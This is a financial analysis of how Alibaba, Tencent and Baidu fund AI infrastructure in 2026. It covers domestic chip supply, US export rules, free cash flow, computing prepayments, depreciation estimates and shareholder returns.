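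Eddie Wu said on that call that Chinese computing power was developing faster than Alibaba had expected. He also expected it to become the main source of the cloud division's growth, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). But the chips will not be available in large volumes for some time. *Alibaba Cloud* (Sean, 2026) reported that Alibaba may scale back its plan for 20 gigawatts of data centres until its own chips arrive. If it does, both its capital expenditure and its revenue from those data centres will be lower for a time.

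Baidu's chip designer, Kunlunxin, has delivered several 10,000-chip clusters since 2025, and Baidu trained an important version of its ERNIE 5.1 model entirely on Chinese hardware, according to 钛媒体's *百度港股涨超8%，昆仑芯估值瞄准500亿美元*. People familiar with the matter said that Tencent had become a customer and that ByteDance was also considering buying Kunlunxin's chips.

Baidu records revenue at once when Kunlunxin sells a chip to Tencent. If Kunlunxin sells the chip to Baidu's own cloud business instead, the sale cancels out in the group's accounts, and Baidu depreciates the chip's production cost. Baidu owned 57.67% of Kunlunxin in May 2026, so about 42% of any profit Kunlunxin makes belongs to other shareholders.

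Kunlunxin applied confidentially for a Hong Kong listing on 1 January 2026, and on 7 May it began preparing for a second listing on Shanghai's STAR Market for technology companies. DoNews, another Chinese technology news site, gave these dates in short reports. At the end of June the company was still planning its Hong Kong share sale.

Estimates of Kunlunxin's value varied widely. A funding round in the winter had valued it at about RMB 21bn. In May, DoNews mentioned a possible valuation of HK$50bn, or about US$6.4bn. A month later, the technology publication The Information reported a target of US$50bn, roughly 16 times the winter valuation. Kunlunxin's revenue in 2025 was reportedly a little over RMB 2bn, so the target was as much as 170 times its annual sales.

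Kunlunxin asked investors in its share sale to buy chips worth three to seven times as much as the shares they wanted, according to The Straits Times' *Baidu’s AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. Reuters could not verify the report. Such orders would raise Kunlunxin's revenue, but they would also make its order book harder to judge, because some buyers might want the shares more than the chips.

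A company that designs its chips in China is still exposed to US rules, because a factory has to make the chips. Foreign factories that use American technology must treat an advanced chip as a restricted AI chip unless they can show that it is not. The November rule gives them fewer ways to show this when the designer is not on an approved list. As a result, T-Head and Kunlunxin will probably depend more on Chinese factories, whose capacity may limit their output more than demand does.

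### The price of memory and processors

The shortage of ordinary processors, memory and drives that pushed up cloud prices in 2026 also made AI servers more expensive. AI chips use a fast type of memory, and manufacturers that make more of it have less factory space for ordinary memory.

Higher memory prices can have a large effect on a budget even if AI chips cost no more than before. Suppose memory makes up a quarter of a server's price, and the price of memory doubles. The server then costs 25% more, so a fixed budget buys 20% fewer servers. A company that still wants the original number has to spend 25% more on them, which raises its capital expenditure without any gain in computing power.

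Lau said in November that equipment prices would stay high through 2027 and fall substantially in 2028. If he is right, companies that buy now will still be recording depreciation based on the higher prices for years after prices fall. A company that spends RMB 10bn on servers at the end of 2026 and depreciates them over five years will record an expense of RMB 2bn a year through 2031. If the same servers cost RMB 6bn at the end of 2028, a competitor that waited until then would record only RMB 1.2bn a year.

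Lau expects the same machines to train models more efficiently and produce more tokens each year. That would make early purchases more useful over time, but it would also make later purchases more useful, at a lower price, so his forecast also supports buying less. Buying in 2026 makes sense only if two years without the machines would cost Tencent more than it could save by waiting, for example because customers had settled on a competitor's product.

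### Whether Chinese supply will catch up

Lau told analysts in November that the US restrictions had set back every company in China. He expected Tencent's next model to take longer, but thought that Chinese suppliers would eventually mature and that all Chinese AI companies would come to rely on them. He considered the Chinese supply already sufficient for running finished models.

Tencent had been releasing a new version of its model about every two months, but the commentator 卫夕指北 thought that pace was over. 卫夕指北 wrote that the rule had largely stopped companies from training a model abroad and running it in China, and expected a difficult period for all Chinese developers. A delay would not save Tencent much money, since it would still have to pay its researchers while they waited for computing power.

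第一财经 reported that Mitchell had seen no harm to Tencent's cloud business. Wu expected the new rules to slow Alibaba Cloud's growth over the next year. The two statements are compatible, because Mitchell was describing the situation two days after the announcement and Wu was forecasting. Alibaba Cloud was also growing faster than Tencent's cloud business, so it needed more new chips to keep up its pace.

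Lau's claim about running models is better supported. Alibaba already serves customers this way, and more efficient models mean each company needs fewer chips. His longer-term claim is harder to test, partly because he gave no date. Baidu and Alibaba have shown that developers can train large models on Chinese chips, but not that they can do it as quickly or cheaply as on Nvidia's. Both companies sell such chips, so they have a reason to present the results favourably.

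Wu expected Alibaba to have more control over the pace of its model development as chip capacity expanded in 2027 and 2028. Until then, whether the companies use slower chips, rent chips at a markup or keep researchers waiting, they will probably pay more for the same amount of training than competitors with unrestricted access to Nvidia's newest chips.

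## Whether the companies can pay for it

All three companies have enough money for their AI spending, but by mid-2026 Alibaba and Tencent were spending more cash than their businesses brought in. Both covered the difference from reserves and borrowing, and Alibaba also sold new shares. All three still had positive free cash flow in the December quarter of 2025, so the shortfalls came after the results that had first worried investors.

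### Capital expenditure and free cash flow

The table shows what each company spent and how much cash it had left (in RMB billion):

| | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba: capital expenditure (cash paid) | 29.0 | – | 67.7 | 50.5 |
| Alibaba: free cash flow | 11.3 | – | −44.7 | −34.5 |
| Tencent: capital expenditure (spending incurred) | 19.6 | 31.9 | 52.8 | 81.4 |
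| Tencent: free cash flow | 34 | – | −13.8 | −69.1 |
| Tencent: free cash flow before computing prepayments | – | – | 37.6 | 16.9 |
| Baidu: capital expenditure (cash paid) | 2.0 | – | 9.4 (average) | 9.4 (average) |
| Baidu: free cash flow | 0.6 | – | – | – |

Tencent counts capital expenditure when it incurs the cost, which may be before it pays. In the September quarter it recorded RMB 81.4bn but paid RMB 65.1bn, so its unpaid bills grew by about RMB 16bn. The December-quarter figure is the total for 2025 minus the first nine months.

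Baidu spent RMB 18.7bn in the June and September quarters together, excluding iQIYI. Its general business had adjusted EBITDA of only RMB 4.5bn in the September quarter, so its free cash flow was probably negative again.

### The December quarter

Alibaba's free cash flow fell by 71%, or RMB 27.7bn. According to Alibaba, cash from operations fell by more, from RMB 70.9bn to RMB 36.0bn, so the spending that it subtracts to reach free cash flow must have dropped by about RMB 7bn. This means that buying more servers did not cause the fall, and it supports the company's explanation that quick commerce was the main cause.

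Baidu's annual figures show a similar pattern. Its free cash flow went from an inflow of RMB 13.1bn in 2024 to an outflow of RMB 15.1bn in 2025. Weaker cash from operations accounted for 86% of that change and higher capital expenditure for the other 14%. Baidu had a small inflow in the December quarter, partly because it spent RMB 1.4bn less on equipment than in the September quarter.

Tencent's free cash flow of RMB 34bn looks strong partly because the company could not get all the chips it wanted. If it had spent as much as it did in the June quarter of 2026, and paid immediately, its free cash flow would have been about RMB 1bn.

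### The change in 2026

By the June quarter, AI was the main reason for Alibaba's cash outflow. TechNode's *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026) reports that cash from operations rose 11% to RMB 22.9bn, but capital expenditure rose 75%, mainly because of AI infrastructure. Alibaba attributed the larger outflow mainly to cloud infrastructure, whereas in March it had blamed quick commerce.

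Alibaba's September quarter was similar. Cash from operations was RMB 5.6bn higher than a year earlier, partly because delivery losses shrank and cloud customers paid in advance (Eastmoney, *阿里最新财报：云外部收入增长64%，下一代超节点产品计划明年一季度推出*, 2026). But capital expenditure was RMB 19.0bn higher. Alibaba attributed the increase to faster expansion of computing capacity, more expensive chip components, extra processors for AI agents, and the timing of purchases (Eastmoney, *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元*, 2026). Timing may also explain why spending was about 25% lower than in the June quarter, so that drop is weak evidence of a slowdown.

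Tencent's capital expenditure in the September quarter was 527% higher than a year earlier (Eastmoney, *资本开支814亿、同比增527%*, 2026). That percentage exaggerates the change because the chip shortage had held spending down to RMB 13.0bn a year earlier. Spending rose 54% from the June quarter, which is a better guide and still a very large increase.

### Tencent's prepayments

Tencent paid in advance for computing, which reduced its free cash flow by RMB 51bn in the June quarter and RMB 86bn in the September quarter. These prepayments total RMB 137bn, slightly more than its capital expenditure in the same two quarters.

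Tencent subtracts these prepayments from cash from operations separately from capital expenditure, so they are probably for computing power that Tencent will use but other companies own. However, 韦 reported only that Tencent described them as payments for "computing procurement". Some of the capacity is for Tencent's own models and products, and some is for its cloud customers. Suppliers can ask for payment in advance during a shortage, and a buyer that agrees is more likely to get the capacity.

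Suppose a company rents computing power for three years and pays the full RMB 12bn on the first day. Free cash flow falls by RMB 12bn in that quarter, but profit falls by only RMB 1bn a quarter. For the rest of the contract, free cash flow is higher than it would be if the company paid the rent each quarter.

Tencent's figure before prepayments, a positive RMB 16.9bn in the September quarter, is useful if the prepayments were exceptional, but Tencent made large prepayments in two quarters in a row, which makes them harder to treat that way. The figure also leaves out a real cost. If Tencent excludes the money when it prepays and has nothing left to pay when it uses the computing power, the cost never appears in this measure.

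Tencent paid about RMB 151bn in capital expenditure and computing prepayments in the September quarter, equal to 73% of its revenue. It may recover some of this money, because it was leaving some of the computing contracts after the new US export rules.

### Depreciation still to come

Most of this spending had not yet reduced profit. Tencent's capital expenditure was RMB 166.2bn in the first nine months of 2026. The commentary in 虎嗅 assumed that at least 80% of Alibaba's and Tencent's capital expenditure was directly related to AI. If Tencent spent 80% on equipment that lasts five years and then has no value, the added depreciation is:

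166.2 × 0.8 ÷ 20 quarters = RMB 6.6bn a quarter

Tencent's quarterly depreciation of property and equipment had already risen by RMB 4.1bn, from RMB 7.9bn in the December quarter to RMB 12.0bn in the September quarter. On these assumptions, equipment it had already bought would add roughly another RMB 2.5bn a quarter, or about RMB 7bn if it were depreciated over three years.

Future purchases matter more. Tencent's managers expected capital expenditure to stay near its peak through 2027. If it remains at RMB 81.4bn a quarter, each quarter's purchases will add about RMB 3.3bn to quarterly depreciation, which would reach about RMB 31bn by the end of 2027. That is RMB 19bn more than in the September 2026 quarter, an increase equal to 28% of that quarter's adjusted operating profit.

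If the RMB 137bn of prepaid computing buys three years of capacity, it will add RMB 11bn to RMB 12bn to costs each quarter while the contracts last. Tencent's September results may already have included a small part of this.

Alibaba's adjusted EBITDA was about RMB 46bn in the September quarter, according to Now Finance's *【阿里】上季經調整盈利飆92% 負自由現金流擴大 盤前升4%後轉跌* (2026). Subtracting adjusted EBITA of RMB 32.6bn leaves RMB 13.4bn, mostly depreciation, compared with RMB 10.7bn in the December quarter. If Alibaba keeps spending RMB 50.5bn a quarter until the middle of 2028, with the same 80% share and five-year life, those purchases will add about RMB 14bn to quarterly depreciation, equal to 43% of September-quarter adjusted EBITA.

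These estimates are probably somewhat high, because older servers will reach the end of their accounting lives and stop adding to depreciation. The new servers will also bring in revenue, but revenue minus other running costs has to grow as much as depreciation to keep profit level.

### Alibaba's RMB 380bn plan

In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would spend at least RMB 380bn on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent in the previous ten years. That is about RMB 32bn a quarter. By November 2025 the company was considering a larger sum, depending on demand and the supply of equipment (Quartr's *Alibaba Group (BABA) Q2 2026 earnings summary*).

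Alibaba is on course to exceed the original figure. If the three years began in April 2025, they were half over at the end of September 2026. By then, total capital expenditure had reached RMB 217bn, or 57% of the plan, excluding the March quarter of 2026. Six more quarters at the September quarter's rate would bring the total to RMB 520bn. Even if only 80% of that went on AI and cloud infrastructure, Alibaba would have spent RMB 416bn on them.

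Eddie Wu said on 19 November that Alibaba might lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032, and that capital expenditure could fall somewhat, according to TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调* (2026). But he expected Alibaba's investment to be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028.

Some of the money may also move from data centres to chips. Caixin reported that Alibaba expected to get most of its new AI computing power from T-Head after 2027 and would invest heavily to expand production.

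饶 reported that Wu expects cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028. Wu's forecast depends on how quickly the servers earn back their cost. In August he said that rising margins might shorten the payback time from three years to two and a half or even two (Jiemian's *阿里吴泳铭：AI算力Capex投资回报确定性非常高，Capex投入三年内回本* (2026)).

Even a good investment needs a lot of money at the start. Suppose a company spends RMB 200bn on servers at the beginning of every year, and each year's servers bring in a third of their cost annually. The company is RMB 133bn short in the first year and RMB 67bn short in the second, so it has to find RMB 200bn before it breaks even in the third. If the servers earn back their cost in two years, it has to find only RMB 100bn. If the company increases its spending every year, it needs more money and takes longer to break even.

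### Alibaba's reserves, borrowing and new shares

Alibaba held RMB 560.2bn in cash and other liquid investments at the end of 2025 and RMB 474.5bn six months later, not counting its debt. After subtracting debt, it had US$42.5bn (about RMB 297bn) at the end of 2025.

Alibaba had been raising money before its outflows grew. In the nine months to December 2025, it raised RMB 21.0bn from convertible notes, which lenders can exchange for Alibaba shares, net of the cost of options that limit dilution. It raised another RMB 11.0bn from exchangeable bonds, which lenders can exchange for shares in another company. In the same period it paid RMB 33.7bn in dividends and spent RMB 7.6bn buying back its own shares, so the new borrowing equalled about three quarters of what it paid out to shareholders.

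Alibaba would save very little by cutting buybacks further. It bought back US$160m of shares in the June quarter, according to 虎嗅, less than 2% of its capital expenditure. Its dividend is larger, at about two thirds of the September quarter's capital expenditure.

In August 2026 Alibaba sold new shares worth HK$80bn and said it would use all the money for AI, mainly infrastructure. The proceeds, about RMB 69bn, would cover roughly three months of capital expenditure at the June rate. At the share price after the March results, a sale of this size would increase the number of shares by about 3.5%, so existing shareholders would own a slightly smaller part of any future profit.

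By a rough estimate, Alibaba's reserves will last almost until Wu's date for positive cash flow. If its debt did not change in the first half of 2026, its net cash was about RMB 211bn at the end of June. Subtracting the September quarter's outflow and adding the proceeds of the share sale would bring that to about RMB 246bn. The outflow averaged RMB 40bn a quarter in the June and September quarters. At that rate, the net cash would last about six more quarters, until the spring of 2028. Dividends or higher spending would use it up sooner.

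Alibaba could keep investing if its net cash ran out, because it would still hold a large gross reserve and could borrow more. Its chief financial officer, Toby Xu, expected the company to gain financial flexibility as its core businesses worked together more closely and more of its AI products earned money, according to Alibaba's *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告* (2026). So far the improvement has been too small to fund the investment, as cash from operations covered less than a third of capital expenditure in the September quarter.

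### Tencent's move into net debt

Tencent's *Announcement of the Results* (2026) for the June quarter shows that its cash minus borrowings fell from RMB 146.9bn at the end of March to RMB 58.2bn at the end of June. At the end of September, Tencent had net debt of RMB 13.7bn.

AI was not the only reason net cash fell. Free cash flow explains only RMB 13.8bn of the RMB 88.7bn fall in the June quarter, so most of the fall must have come from other uses of cash, such as payments to shareholders and new investments. But in the September quarter, the free cash outflow of RMB 69.1bn was almost as large as the fall in net cash. Tencent also received RMB 8.4bn more from selling investments than it spent on new ones, which covered part of the outflow.

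Tencent's net debt is small for a company of its size. It equalled about two weeks of adjusted EBITDA, which was RMB 84.9bn in the September quarter. Interest and related expenses rose by 14% from the June quarter to RMB 3.7bn, but this was still less than the RMB 4.0bn Tencent earned in interest income.

Tencent has also been returning less money to shareholders. 虎嗅 put its buybacks in the first half of 2026 at 24.4bn, presumably in Hong Kong dollars, a third less than a year earlier. Stopping the buybacks would save about RMB 42bn a year, roughly half of Tencent's capital expenditure in the September quarter.

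### Baidu's buybacks and first dividend

Baidu chose to return more money to shareholders while Alibaba and Tencent were returning less. In February 2026 its board authorised buybacks of up to US$5bn by the end of 2028. It also adopted the company's first dividend policy, and may make the first payment by the end of 2026. If Baidu uses the whole buyback amount, it will spend about RMB 35bn, almost three times its capital expenditure in 2025.

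Baidu had large savings to pay for the plan, although its business used more cash than it generated in 2025. At the end of the year it held RMB 239bn in cash, deposits and similar investments, against RMB 90bn of loans, notes and convertible notes. The difference, about RMB 150bn, was about half of Baidu's market value after its February results, although some of the cash and debt belonged to iQIYI. Shareholders who doubt that Baidu will earn a good return on AI have a reason to want some of that money back.

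Baidu was also borrowing more, and its loans and notes grew by RMB 18bn during 2025. RMB 150bn would cover four years of capital expenditure at its average rate in mid-2026, or three years if it completed the buybacks. Baidu's ability to pay therefore depends less on its reserves than on whether its cloud business can replace the cash that search advertising used to bring in.

### ByteDance and the US companies

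Capital expenditure at Alibaba and Tencent was RMB 120bn in the June quarter. ByteDance does not publish its accounts, but 虎嗅 guessed that it spent at least about as much as Tencent, and estimated that the three companies' AI-related capital expenditure totalled close to RMB 150bn. It placed Baidu and the video company Kuaishou, among others, far behind, at RMB 6bn to RMB 8bn a quarter.

Competition with ByteDance makes it harder for the others to spend less. 虎嗅 argued that none of the three could stop first without falling behind, and expected the race to last at least another year. ByteDance doesn't publish its accounts, so Alibaba and Tencent have to decide how much to spend without knowing how much it can afford.

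The largest US cloud companies are building on a larger scale. TMTPost's *吴泳铭首先要给20GW“找工作”* compared companies by the electrical power of their data centres. Goldman Sachs and other institutions put Alibaba Cloud's capacity at about 4 to 6 gigawatts in 2026. Microsoft reportedly plans 38 gigawatts by 2032, almost twice Alibaba's target of 20 gigawatts, which Alibaba may now lower. Alibaba would have to add about 2.5 gigawatts a year to reach that target, while Amazon's cloud business has added more than 3 in a single year.

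Electrical power is only a rough measure of computing power. Alibaba plans to rely increasingly on its own chips, and if they do less work per unit of electricity, the gap in computing power could be wider than the gap in gigawatts. But a smaller company doesn't need to match Microsoft's worldwide capacity to serve customers in China.

### Who bears the cost

Those who think the companies can afford the spending point to their low debt. In August, 虎嗅 considered both Alibaba and Tencent financially sound and expected them to rely mainly on borrowing in the short term. It did not rule out share sales, noting that Google, long known for its large cash reserves, had also raised money from shareholders. The case is strongest for Tencent, whose operations would have brought in about RMB 89bn in the September quarter without prepayments, enough to cover its capital expenditure payments.

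A company that is in no danger of failing can still be a poor investment. Shareholders have already borne part of the cost through smaller buybacks and, at Alibaba, new shares. They will bear more through depreciation if revenue grows too slowly. 虎嗅 also argued that investors had stopped rewarding companies simply for raising capital expenditure and had begun to care more about cash flow.

Share prices in November fit that view. Tencent's and Alibaba's shares reached their lowest level in a year on 19 November, the day after Tencent's results and before Alibaba published its own. But the whole Hong Kong market was falling and the new US chip rules were three days old, so reasons other than cash flow could also have pushed the shares down.

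The pressure will probably last for some time. 财新 reported that Tencent's heavy investment in computing would continue until 2028, and Wu's forecast for Alibaba points to the same year. The companies could cut back sooner if demand weakens. 虎嗅 wrote that they might have to reconsider their plans if growth in AI revenue reversed in late 2026 or early 2027. Cutting back would improve free cash flow almost at once, but depreciation on the servers they had already bought would continue for years, with less revenue to cover it.
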